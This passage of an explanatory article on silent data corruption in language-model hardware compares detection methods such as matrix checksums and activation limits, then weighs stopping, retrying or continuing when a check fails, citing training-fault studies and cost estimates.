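| Checksums on matrix products | Extra work in about 31% of the matrix calculations in the selective version | Damaged weights, small errors, errors outside the checked layers |
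| Limits on activation values (FT2) | 3.42% more running time | Wrong values within the normal range, damage present from the start |
| First token generated twice | 3.37% more time to the first token | Damaged weights or cache, errors in later tokens |

ECC and a file checksum are the best starting point, because they add little overhead and cover damage that would otherwise persist for a long time. On a computer without ECC, regular checks of the weights in memory are the next priority. Checks on calculations make more sense for a large fleet, which probably includes a few defective GPUs, or where one wrong answer would have serious consequences. BitShield adds checks for compiled models, and Rotated Robustness limits the harm from undetected bit flips.

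### Stopping or continuing

When a check fails, the program can stop, repeat the work or continue with a possible error. Stopping is often less disruptive than it seems. If a server receives 1,000 requests an hour and needs 30 seconds to reload its weights, a reload delays about eight requests. If the server keeps running with a damaged weight that makes 1% of answers wrong, it gives about ten wrong answers an hour until someone notices. Users can resend a delayed request, but they may have acted on a wrong answer by the time the error is found.

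The case for stopping is stronger in training, where an error can become part of the model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on healthy servers with models trained on servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because of silent errors. Most of the errors in individual calculations were small, but training could still end with different weights, and some errors caused sudden jumps in the training loss. Different weights aren't necessarily worse, but the developer can't easily find out which abilities the errors affected.

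Repeating the affected work can avoid a long interruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) repeat the latest training step when a weight update looks suspicious. This limited the harm in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The connections between Delta's GPUs similarly resend data when a checksum is wrong. Cui and colleagues credit this for the 34% of jobs that finished normally despite a connection error.

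False alarms also do less harm when the response is a quick retry. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector for training errors on two small models and recorded one false alarm in 1,628 steps. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 61 false alarms. Stopping the job for ten minutes each time would waste about ten hours, while retrying would add only 61 steps. The detector caught 71% of the injected faults in one model and 63% in the other, but only 43% and 41% when the fault corrupted ten numbers. A run without alarms can therefore still contain small errors.

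If the retry succeeds, the fault was probably brief and the program can carry on. If it fails, the program should reload the weights and try again. If that fails too, the operator should take the machine out of service and move the work elsewhere. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large GPU system needs 5% to 20% extra machines to cover failures, which in their example costs over a million dollars a month.

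Continuing to run a damaged model can be the better choice when stopping is more dangerous than a slightly worse result and there is no backup. A car that relies on a neural network to recognise obstacles can't switch the network off in traffic. It needs to keep using the network but treat its output as less reliable, slow down and warn the driver until it can stop safely. An offline device with a single copy of its model could switch off a damaged block, as BitFlipScope does, if it tells the user that quality has fallen.

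It's also reasonable to keep using a damaged model when another step will catch its mistakes. If a programmer thoroughly tests every generated program, a few more failures do little harm. The same model shouldn't stay in use if it sends payments or gives medical advice without review, because nothing would catch an error before it took effect.
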